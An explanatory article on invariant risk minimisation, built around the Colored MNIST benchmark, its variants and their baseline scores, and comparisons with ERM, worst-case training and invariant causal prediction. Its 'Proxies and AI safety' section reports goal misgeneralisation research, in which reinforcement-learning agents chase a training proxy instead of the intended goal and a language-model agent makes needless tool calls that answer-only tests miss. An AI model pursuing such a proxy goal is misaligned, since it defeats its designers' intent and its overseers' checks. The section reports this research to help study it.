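# Invariant Risk Minimisation and Related Debiasing Methods Tested on Colored MNIST

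## Spurious correlations and training data from several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a way of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that the model relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Models often do well on data like their training data but badly elsewhere because they have learned a pattern specific to the place the training data came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed IRM as a remedy in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) and demonstrated it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but is misleading at test time. Researchers have disputed ever since how often the method works, and many related "debiasing" methods now address the same problem.

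### What ordinary training rewards

Supervised learning starts from examples, each an input x (a photograph, say) with a label y (the name of the animal in it). A loss function ℓ gives every prediction a number, higher for worse predictions. Ordinary training pools all n examples and looks for the model f with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

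Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) trains a model by minimising its average loss on the training examples. This average is an estimate of the risk, the statistical term for expected loss. The justification for ERM assumes that later examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they do, a correlation that lowers the training loss will, given enough data, also lower the loss on later examples, so there is no reason to keep the model from using it.

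Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem of spurious correlations with a thought experiment. A neural network is trained on photographs of cows and camels, with most of the cows in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. It reaches a low training error but misclassifies easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". This is a good solution by the standard of the training objective, since the colour of the ground predicts the animal in the training photographs.

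The example of cows and camels is hypothetical, but there is some real evidence for the part about cows. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the results of running a commercial image tagger on a few pictures of cows. The tagger gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for an animal in a pasture. For one seaside picture, its top five labels included no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal". These are only a few pictures, so the paper's main experiment is better evidence. It used camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion) at 20 locations in the American Southwest. A classifier trained at ten of the locations got 20.83% of test images wrong at those same locations and 41.08% wrong at nine new ones. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. The background does not seem to explain all of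 it either. When the classifier saw only a box cropped around each animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new locations was still more than twice the rate at the training locations.

ERM does not always fail in this way. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues concede that if some available model makes no errors in any setting, driving the training error to zero is a sensible way to find a rule that holds everywhere, though it may take data from a great many settings. If an animal's shape always determined its label, and the network could learn shape, using the grass in the background could not reduce the error any further. Problems arise when the background helps correct errors that remain after using shape, or when it is so much easier to detect that training settles on it first. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations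 in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a trade-off of the first kind for a regression problem, where some reliance on a misleading feature can improve the test loss if the test data resemble the training data.

A held-out test set from the same source will not expose the problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network classified new images with the same arrangement correctly, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned position and ignored shape, though either rule fit the training images. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove such shortcuts, since many reflect real regularities, such as grazing cows usually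 standing on grass.

Much larger models, trained on very large and varied data, still relied on misleading correlations in 2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 types of misleading correlation found in real image-question benchmarks. The best model answered 37.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. This score is a poor guide to error rates in everyday use, because the benchmark was developed from mistakes that one model, GPT-4o, had already made, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

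### Environments, and what shuffling destroys

If a model cannot separate shape from grass using the training data alone, it needs more information. Arjovsky and colleagues look for it in the record of where each example came from, which standard practice discards. For example, the handwriting in MNIST, the best-known digit dataset, came from different writers working under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures of writers. This makes the test easier to pass and removes any record of which patterns held for every writer.

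Pooling data from several environments can hide differences between them. Suppose that grass appears behind 80% of the cows in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another. If the two sets contain equal numbers of cows, the pooled figure is 85%, the same as if each country's figure were 85%. Only by keeping the sets separate can we see that the link between cows and grass varies by country, and so may be weaker or absent in a third.

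An environment is a separately labelled part of the data, collected under its own conditions and so with its own distribution. The data in it might come from one country, hospital, year or experimental condition. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the image, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

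An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment. A spurious feature predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. In the thought experiment, the animal's shape is invariant and the landscape is spurious. A network receives only pixels and has to compute features like these from them. It therefore helps to divide the model into a representation, usually written Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The goal of IRM is to learn a representation for which the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment.

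Separate environments also allow a stricter definition of success than average loss. Write R^e(f) for the risk of model f in environment e, that is, its expected loss on examples from that environment. Let $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ be the environments available in training and $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ the much larger set that the model might conceivably meet. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a model by its out-of-distribution (OOD) risk, the worst it does anywhere in the larger set:

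$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

The maximum in the formula runs over environments that nobody has sampled, so no one can compute it from the training data. Any method meant to lower it must rely on an assumption about how unseen environments relate to the seen ones.

### Structural equations and a worked case

Arjovsky and colleagues take that assumption from the theory of causation. A structural equation expresses a variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations, for instance by holding a variable at a fixed value, and leaves the others unchanged.

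The first example in "Invariant Risk Minimization" is the task of predicting a label Y from two variables, X₁ and X₂. X₁ is random noise with variance σ², Y equals X₁ plus independent noise with the same variance, and X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. X₁ is therefore a cause of the label, and X₂ is an effect of it. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

The rule "predict X₁" has an average squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, or 15 overall if the two supply equal amounts of data. ERM's least-squares solution on the pooled data puts a weight of 15/16 on X₂ and 1/16 on X₁, because X₂ is a more accurate reading of the label. This lowers the average squared error to 15/16. But if an intervention fixes X₂ at one million, the ERM model predicts a value near 937,500 whatever the label is, while "predict X₁" performs as before. Since an intervention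 could set X₂ to any number, every linear rule that gives X₂ nonzero weight has unbounded worst-case risk.

This problem can be detected in the training data if the environments are kept separate. A regression on both variables, fitted to each environment separately, gives X₂, the effect of the label, a weight of 10/11 in one environment and 20/21 in the other. A regression on X₁ alone, the cause of the label, gives it a weight of exactly 1 in both.

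The invariant rule is a poor choice if X₂ is sure to behave as it did in training, because its error is 15 when an error below 1 was possible. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, state that the aim is low risk in the worst case and that ERM already handles the average. The choice of invariant rule also depends on which interventions are allowed. Arjovsky and colleagues allow an intervention only if no variable ends up causing itself, the expected value of the label given its direct causes stays the same, and the noise in the label stays within a finite range. If the first two equations could change so that X₁ no longer led to Y in the same way, "predict X₁" would fail as well.

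### The dispute over the word "spurious"

Rosenfeld and colleagues study the same problem but avoid the term "spurious". In their model the label generates the features, including those whose distribution shifts between environments. They argue that a feature's correlation with the label is not spurious if the label causes the feature, however poorly the correlation generalises to other environments, so they call the shifting features "environmental" instead. X₂ in the example above is not spurious by their standard, and neither is the colour in Colored MNIST, which depends on the label by construction.

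In ordinary statistical usage, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, produced by chance or by a third variable that influences both sides. The image benchmark *Spawrious* (2023) stays close to this definition, starting from features that neither cause the class nor result from it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for three mechanisms: the label produces the feature, a hidden common cause produces both, or the selection of examples brings the two together. The example of cows pictured on grass falls under selection, at least as Arjovsky and colleagues describe it.

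Most papers on spurious correlations do not define them causally. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers and found that 12 (4%) relied on a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation, made in 44% of the papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data. Other objections were that it was irrelevant to the task, that it was harmful, or that a human would not use it. Many papers made more than one objection.

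A correlation can be spurious under one of the two main usages but not under the other. Bell and Wang mention the tides and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, yet it is stable, and someone could reasonably use it to predict the tide. X₂ is the reverse case, since it is causally connected to the label but unreliable as a predictor.

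For IRM, the stability of a correlation matters more than its origin. From here on, a "spurious" feature is, as defined earlier, one that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes between environments. This follows Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Bell and Wang point out that, under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on which environments are considered, and authors seldom specify them. If the environments are unrestricted, every correlation is spurious, because some conceivable distribution breaks it.

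### Proxies and AI safety

The same failure can affect what an AI system pursues as well as what it predicts. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to a chosen outcome. In the video game CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation. It requires a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but stops doing so later, and they compare it to supervised models that use unreliable features. They also think it may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its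 abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. The reward was for reaching the coin throughout, so correcting it would not have helped. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an AI system can come to pursue an undesired goal even when its designers have specified the right one.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in language-model agents. They trained an agent on factual questions, which call for web search, and mathematical problems, which call for a code interpreter, and attached an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index reference to the factual questions only. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, the trained agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers would have missed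 the needless searching almost entirely. The setting was synthetic, and tags suggestive of code, attached to the mathematical problems, produced little needless use of the interpreter, apparently because the agent had made little progress on those problems.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. This approach requires levels where the coin and the end of the level are in different places, and a reward that is correct in those levels. With IRM, according to Grunenwald and colleagues, nobody has to identify the misleading feature in advance, but the data must be divided into environments in a way that exposes variation in how that feature relates to the label.

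## How Colored MNIST is built and what its scores mean

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST with two training environments and a third for testing. In each, they chose how well color predicts the label and how accurate a model could be without using color. Photographs of cows make a poor test of a debiasing method because nobody knows exactly how well grass predicts cows or how accurate a model could be without using the grass.

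### The construction

The recipe for each image has four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Set a colour code equal to the final label, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
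4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

A handwritten 7, for example, starts with the label 1. If step 2 flips the label, the correct answer becomes 0, and the image is green with probability 0.9 in the second training environment. If it is green, its colour matches the new label even though its digit does not.

The flip rates determine how well each cue predicts the label. The digit predicts the label correctly for 75% of images in every environment, so it is the invariant feature. The colour is the spurious feature because it predicts the label correctly for 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments (85% if we pool equal amounts of data from both), but for only 10% at test.

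Colour's reliability differs by only ten percentage points between the two training environments, and its reliability in the test environment is far outside that range. Reweighting the training environments does not help, because colour is at least 80% reliable in any mixture of the two. A method has to detect that colour's reliability varies between environments and ignore colour for that reason.

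Nothing else changes between environments. The digits and label proportions stay the same, which makes the task easier for some alternatives to IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that conditional domain adaptation, a family of methods that tries to match the distribution of features within each class across environments, could in principle solve Colored MNIST equally well. It would fail if the mix of digits also changed. A high score is therefore weak evidence that IRM's condition is better than the one used in conditional domain adaptation.

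### Why the labels are noisy

Step 2 is the most important choice in the design. Flipping a quarter of the labels makes the digit, which the model is meant to use, a weaker predictor than colour in the training data. Without the flips, the digit would predict the label perfectly and, like the animal's shape in the earlier example, leave no errors for colour to correct.

The two kinds of flip are independent, so we can work out how often each combination occurs:

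| | Pooled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour both match the label | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only the colour matches | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Only the digit matches | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% | 22.5% |

When the two cues conflict in training, colour is right almost twice as often as the digit. The most accurate rule on the training data is therefore to always follow colour, and reading the digits better would not change any of its predictions. In the test set, the cues conflict on 70% of images, made up of 67.5% where the digit is right and 2.5% where colour is right.

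Consider a model that reads digits perfectly and, when the cues conflict, follows the digit in a share q of cases and colour in the rest. Its expected accuracy is

$$\text{training} = 85\% - 10\% \times q, \qquad \text{test} = 10\% + 65\% \times q$$

A model that uses only the digit (q = 1) scores ten points lower in training than one that uses only colour (q = 0), but 65 points higher at test. Someone who saw only the training scores would therefore choose the colour model.

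It also matters that the colour copies the noisy label, because it then carries information about the coin flip in step 2, which cannot be inferred from the shape of the digit. If step 3 had copied the preliminary label instead, colour would match the final label in 65% and 70% of training images, less often than the digit does, and would add no information for a model that could read digits.

In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) measured how ERM's accuracy changes as colour goes from the weaker cue to the stronger. They kept label noise at 25%, so the digit predicted the label 75% of the time, and varied how often colour matched the label in a single training set. On test data with the colours reversed, ERM's accuracy was 73.8% when colour was uninformative (a 50% match), 66.7% at a 70% match, 27.3% at 90% and 0% at 100%. The largest drop came between 70% and 90%, the interval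 in which colour becomes more predictive than the digit.

Part of this drop may come from the test set getting harder. A model that follows colour can score 0% only if colour is wrong on every test image, so the test colours seem to have become more misleading as the training colours became more reliable. If the test set mirrored the training set at each setting, a calculation like the one above shows that the model followed the digit in about 95%, 82%, 27% and 0% of conflicts. So the model also came to rely more on colour, and the harder test set does not explain the whole drop. The 82% is still lower than we would expect from an ideal learner, which would follow the digit in every conflict at that setting.

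The dialogue that closes "Invariant Risk Minimization" gives some reason to think that a 25% label noise rate is unusual for photographs. People label photographs by looking at them, often with several annotators to settle disagreements, so the image nearly determines the label and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. The dialogue contrasts this with an X-ray labeled from a biopsy result, which is information from outside the image. Colored MNIST is closer to the X-ray case, so ERM's failure on it is weak evidence about tasks with clean labels.

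### Reading the baseline scores

Arjovsky and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons, which are simple fully connected networks, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives their baselines and the score a rule using only colour would get.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on the coloured images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
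| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Digit alone, read perfectly (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing (calculated) | 50% | 50% |

ERM scores well below chance at test, as we would expect of a model that relies mainly on colour. But both its training and test scores differ slightly from what colour alone would give.

The training score is 2.4 points above 85%, the highest accuracy any rule can reach on new images from the training environments. Colour is the stronger cue in both environments, so the best possible rule is to follow it. The training set has tens of thousands of images, so chance cannot explain the difference. The network must have fitted label noise by memorising the labels of some training images for which colour gives the wrong answer. Nothing in an image shows that it is one of these exceptions, so memorising them does not improve accuracy on new images from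 the same environments.

The test score of 17.1% is 7.1 points higher than a model that used only colour would get. By the formula above, it corresponds to a model that follows the digit in about 11% of conflicts. The most likely explanation is again that the network fits noise. Colour is wrong on 15% of the training images, and in three quarters of these the digit matches the label. A network that memorises these images individually will learn something about shape, and will sometimes follow shape over colour on the test set. If this is right, the extra seven points come from overfitting and should not count as robustness.

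The greyscale model is the same kind of network without access to colour. Its test score of 73.0% is two points below the 75% ceiling, but label noise makes this shortfall look smaller than it is. A model that puts a fraction a of the digits in the correct half (0–4 or 5–9) has an expected accuracy of 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a), or 0.25 + 0.5a. A score of 73.0% therefore means that a is 96%, so the model puts about 4% of digits in the wrong half. For a model that ignores colour, each point of test accuracy corresponds to two points of accuracy in classifying digits. The greyscale score is a more practical target than 75% for any method that uses this network, and it is the natural comparison for IRM's 66.9%.

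A model that ignores colour can score at most 75% on the test set, but one that took green to mean class 1 and red to mean class 0 would score 90%. Nothing in the training environments would lead a model to that rule, so a test score clearly above 75% would suggest that information from the test environment had influenced the training or the choice of model.

Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret because different failures can produce the same test score. A model that ignores both digit and colour and gives every image the same label scores about 50% at test. So does a model that uses both, following the digit in 62% of the images where the two conflict. The two models differ in their training scores, which are about 50% for the first and 79% for the second.

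### The two-bit model

Much of the later theory uses a simpler version of the task. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, replace the image with two binary inputs, X₁ for the digit's class and X₂ for its colour. (These are not the X₁ and X₂ of the earlier regression example.) All variables take the values −1 and +1, and the data come from three equations:

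$$Y \leftarrow \mathrm{Rad}(0.5), \qquad X_1 \leftarrow Y \cdot \mathrm{Rad}(\alpha), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y \cdot \mathrm{Rad}(\beta)$$

Rad(δ) is a random sign that equals −1 with probability δ and +1 otherwise. So α is the probability that the digit's class disagrees with the label, and β is the probability that the colour does. A pair (α, β) describes an environment completely. Colored MNIST corresponds to training environments (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.1) and a test environment (0.25, 0.9). The two-bit model generates the digit's class from the label and Colored MNIST does the reverse, but the probabilities are the same as long as the two classes are equally common.

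Under squared loss, the ERM predictor outputs the average label in the pooled training data for each combination of digit and colour. This is about 0.89 when both are +1 and about −0.31 when the digit is +1 and the colour is −1, so the sign of the prediction follows the colour. A predictor that uses only the digit outputs 0.5 or −0.5. Kamath and colleagues define the loss as half the squared error. In the test environment, the loss is 0.985 for the ERM predictor, 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero, and 0.375 for the digit-only predictor, which has the same loss in training.

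They also consider every environment in which α stays fixed and β lies strictly between 0 and 1. Only the predictor that always outputs zero and the one that uses the digit alone are invariant across this whole set. The digit-only predictor is therefore the only nontrivial solution, and we can check directly whether a method finds it.

The two-bit model leaves out the pixels, and the analysis uses exact probabilities instead of a finite sample. ERM therefore has nothing to memorise, and its accuracy is exactly 85% in training and 10% at test. If a method gives the wrong answer here even when solved exactly, its objective is at fault, rather than a small sample or a badly trained network.

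The noise is also easy to change. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, α is 0.1 in all environments, while β is 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 at test. This makes the digit the stronger cue in training. ERM's predictions always have the same sign as the digit, so it classifies 90% of test examples correctly even though the colours have reversed. But it still uses colour, which accuracy alone does not show. Its predictions are less confident when colour disagrees with the digit, and its loss rises from about 0.15 in training to 0.28 at test, while the digit-only predictor's loss is 0.18 throughout.

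### Other datasets with the same name

Several other datasets go by the name Colored MNIST or something close to it. Some of them pose a different problem.

The ten-colour versions differ most. Four papers that use such a dataset are *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim and colleagues, 2019), *REPAIR* (Li and Vasconcelos, 2019), *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng and colleagues, 2020) and *Learning from Failure* (Nam and colleagues, 2020). The task is to name the digit itself, and each of the ten digits has its own usual colour. The single training set has few images whose colour does not fit their digit, and no added label noise. Shape is therefore the more accurate cue, and a perfect model would score 100%. A network relies on colour because it is easier to learn. IRM cannot use such a training set until someone divides it into environments.

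DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), keeps the two classes, the 25% noise and the three environments, but uses each environment in turn as the test set. This changes the problem in two of the three cases, because the training data then include the environment with reversed colours. Colour matches the label in only about half of the pooled images, so ordinary training should rely on the digit instead. An ideal ERM model would then score 75%, 75% and 10%, an average of 53%, which could easily be mistaken for guessing because guessing would score 50%.

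Pal and colleagues use a version with the original classes and noise but a single training set, in which colour usually matches the label 90% of the time. Even within their paper, ERM's reference score depends on the network. It is 27.3% in their main comparison and about 10% when they switch off the debiasing part of their own model.

Other work measures worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and colour where the model does worst. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with a much larger, pretrained network and colour correlations from 80% to 99%. Its best worst-group score is 73.6%, which is consistent with the 75% ceiling that the usual label noise would impose. Between the weakest and strongest correlation, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 30.9% to 8.5% while its average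 accuracy rose from 38.2% to 50.7%, so a model can become worse by one measure and better by the other. The paper also reports average accuracy on a second dataset of the same name, which has two training environments.

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, change the causal structure. Colour depends on whether the digit is odd or even, with one colour appearing on 5/8 of even digits and 3/8 of odd ones in every environment. In one version of the task, the label depends only on parity, so colour adds nothing for a model that can recognise the digit. In the other, colour also raises or lowers the probability of the label, by 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 in the three training environments. In some test environments, this effect is reversed or absent. Colour is a cause of the label in this second version, so discarding it can lose useful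 information even though its effect is unstable.

| Version | Classes | Label noise | Training data | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 2 (digits 0–4, 5–9) | 25% | 2 environments | Accuracy in 1 test environment with colours reversed |
| DomainBed | 2 (digits 0–4, 5–9) | 25% | 2 of 3 environments at a time | Accuracy in the third, often averaged over all three choices |
| Ten-colour versions | 10 | None added | 1 set, few counterexamples | Usually accuracy on images whose colours no longer follow the digit |
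| Pal and colleagues | 2 (digits 0–4, 5–9) | 25% | 1 set | Accuracy with colours as in training, and reversed |
| Park and colleagues | 2 | Apparently 25% | 1 set with group labels in the main tests | Worst-group and average accuracy |
| Slavutsky and Blei | 2 (label depends on odd or even, and in one version on colour) | Label random given parity and colour | 3 environments where colour affects the label | Gap to the best possible accuracy in each test environment |

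The same model can get very different scores on these tests. A model that predicts from colour alone scores 10% on the original test set and, if it always takes red to mean class 1, averages 60% over DomainBed's three environments. Its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it is wrong on every image whose colour does not match the label. A colour-only model also scores about 10% on a ten-class test set with random colours, but there 10% is what guessing would give.

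Good models also score differently on different versions of the task. A model that reads every digit correctly and ignores colour gets 75% on the original task and 100% on a ten-colour one. The gap that Slavutsky and Blei report is measured from a different baseline again. The greyscale model of Arjovsky and colleagues scores 73%, which is two points below the ceiling for models that ignore colour and 17 points below the 90% that the best predictor for that test environment would reach by reversing the link between colour and label.

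## What invariant risk minimisation asks of a model

We know that a model should use the digit on Colored MNIST because we know how the data was generated. IRM has to select the digit using only data from the two training environments. It relies on a condition that the digit satisfies and colour does not.

### Invariant predictors

Arjovsky and colleagues state the condition in terms of the representation Φ and the classifier w, a word they use even when the label is a number. A representation yields an invariant predictor across a set of environments $\mathcal{E}$ if a single classifier has the lowest possible risk in all of them:

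$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

Here w∘Φ is the whole model, which applies Φ and then w. The arg min is the set of classifiers with the lowest risk in environment e when Φ supplies the features. The risk may differ between environments, but the same w must minimise it in all of them.

The condition has a simpler form for two common losses. Under squared loss, the best prediction for an example with features h is the average label of all examples with those features. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, it is the proportion of each class among them. One classifier can therefore be optimal in two environments e and e′ only if

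$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every h that occurs in both. Kamath and colleagues prove that the two forms are equivalent for squared loss and for the two-class version of cross-entropy. The restriction to shared values of h leaves a gap. A representation that reveals which environment each example came from has no shared values, so it passes automatically.

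We can apply this test to Colored MNIST by calculating the probability of class 1 under several representations, assuming the classes are equally common and the model identifies every digit correctly.

| Representation | Value of the features | First training environment | Second training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 5–9 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | Red | 80% | 90% |
| Digit and colour | 5–9, red | 92% | 96% |
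| Digit and colour | 5–9, green | 43% | 25% |
| Constant | Same for every image | 50% | 50% |

The digit passes. Colour fails, and so does the combination of the two, because a green 7 implies different odds in the two environments.

### The two levels of the objective

The last row of the table shows a problem. A representation that maps every image to the same value also passes, since the average label is the same in both environments, but it is useless for prediction. IRM therefore combines the condition with the training loss:

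$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

The constraint is the inner level of the optimisation problem. For a given representation, it requires finding the best classifiers in each environment and checking whether any classifier is best in all of them. The outer level picks the representation-classifier pair with the lowest total training loss among those that satisfy the constraint. Without the constraint, the objective would be ERM with equal weight on each environment.

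In the two-bit model, the constraint rules out the ERM predictor. The outer minimisation then excludes the constant predictor, because the digit-only predictor has a lower loss.

This objective is hard to optimise directly because every change to the representation requires refitting in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues train their networks with IRMv1, which replaces the constraint with a penalty on a gradient.

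### The regression example in numbers

The objective can be solved by hand for the earlier regression example, in which X₁ causes the label Y and Y causes X₂. Its two training environments differ only in σ², the variance of both X₁ and the noise in Y. The table gives the best least-squares rule for each choice of inputs.

| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 | Average squared error in each |
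|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 and 40 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

The weights in the last row come from treating the inputs as two noisy readings of Y. X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance σ² and X₂ by noise of variance 1, so the best combination gives X₂ σ² times the weight of X₁. That ratio changes with σ², and only the rule that uses X₁ alone keeps the same weight.

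A representation could also blend the inputs into a single feature, aX₁ + bX₂. We can absorb any multiplier from the classifier into a and b, so the question is when the feature itself is the best prediction it allows. In an environment with variance σ², this requires

$$\sigma^2 (a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0$$

For the equation to hold at both 10 and 20, the bracket must be zero, and then b must be zero as well. That leaves a = 0, which always predicts zero, and a = 1, which predicts X₁. Their average errors are 30 and 15, so IRM selects X₁. Two environments are enough here, at least among linear representations.

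### Pooling, worst-case training and feature matching

Arjovsky and colleagues use the same example to argue that four earlier approaches fail to learn this rule. ERM pools the data, which gives X₂ a weight of 15/16. Changing the mixture of environments only moves that weight between 10/11 and 20/21.

Another approach is to minimise the loss in whichever training environment is worst:

$$R^{rob}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \left( R^e(f) - r_e \right)$$

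The constants r_e are baselines that keep a very noisy environment from dominating. Minimising the largest R^e(f) − r_e resembles the goal of minimising OOD risk, which is also a maximum over environments. However, Proposition 2 in "Invariant Risk Minimization" shows that, under standard smoothness and regularity conditions, the solution is a stationary point of a weighted average of the environments' risks. To prove it, we can rewrite the problem as minimising M subject to R^e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every environment e. Each constraint has a multiplier λ_e ≥ 0, and at the solution the gradient of the sum of λ_e R^e(f) is zero, so the multipliers act as the weights.

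For least squares, this makes worst-case training another form of pooling. With the baselines at zero, the worse environment, with variance 20, receives all the weight, so X₂ gets a coefficient of 20/21, which is larger than under ERM. Using the variance of the label as the baseline shifts all the weight to the other environment, and the coefficient becomes 10/11. The proposition is weaker for a neural network, because a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum. Group DRO, another debiasing method, applies the same worst-case idea to groups of examples.

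Feature matching, a common technique in domain adaptation, is used to find a representation that has the same distribution in every environment. This rules out X₁, because its variance doubles between the environments. Every linear combination of X₁ and X₂ has a larger variance in the second environment unless both weights are zero, so a linear method that enforced an exact match would discard both inputs.

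### Invariant causal prediction

The fourth approach is the source of IRM's central idea. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, set out to find the direct causes of a variable Y from data collected under several conditions, without knowing what changed between them. They assume that some subset S* of the inputs predicts Y in the same way in every environment:

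$$Y^e = \mu + X^e \gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

The weights γ* are nonzero only for inputs in S*. The noise ε^e has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the inputs in S*. The inputs may have any distribution. In a linear structural model, the direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption if no environment intervenes on Y and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

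Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has three steps:

1. For each subset of the inputs, fit a regression of Y on that subset.
2. Test whether the weights and the distribution of the residuals (the errors left over) are the same in every environment, and reject the subset if they are not.
3. Report the inputs that appear in every subset that survived.

The third step is needed because several subsets may pass the test. If the test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most α, then S* passes with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it passes, every reported input belongs to S*. So the chance that ICP reports a false cause is at most α, whatever the environments are. With poor environments, ICP reports fewer inputs. With only one environment, the empty subset passes and ICP reports nothing. In linear Gaussian models, a separate intervention on each variable other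 than Y is enough to recover every cause.

Peters and colleagues tested ICP on activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes, taken from 160 unmodified samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Of the eight predicted cause-and-effect pairs they could check against deletion experiments, six were correct, while random guesses would be expected to be correct 9.2% of the time. Four alternative methods got at most two of their top eight right. Eight pairs is a small sample, though, and under other settings the correct share fell as low as 9 out of 21.

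In the regression example, ICP rejects all four subsets of the features. It rejects X₁ alone because the residual variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, even though the weight on X₁ is the same in both. ICP then reports no causes, so it gives no prediction rule, although this result is not an error. IRM succeeds because its condition concerns only the average label for given features. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023), a paper on robust regression, also distinguishes the conditional mean from the whole conditional distribution.

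The example favoured IRM, and a small change reverses the result. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 10 in both environments and only the variance of X₁ rises from 10 to 20. With unlimited data, ICP now accepts two subsets: X₁ alone, and X₁ together with X₂, with weights of 1/11 and 10/11 in both environments. It reports X₁, the only input they share. IRM takes the invariant predictor with the lowest loss, which uses X₂, so an intervention on X₂ can still ruin its predictions. IRM therefore lacks the safeguard in ICP's third step and depends more heavily on having environments where the misleading relation visibly changes.

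Arjovsky and colleagues compared the practical version of IRM with ICP and ERM on eight simulated versions of the example, with ten-dimensional X₁ and X₂ and three training environments. IRM estimated the weights most accurately in all eight. ICP tended to reject most inputs, so it gave little weight to the effects of the label, but it also gave too little to the causes. In half of the versions, the noise in the label varied between environments, which violates ICP's assumption.

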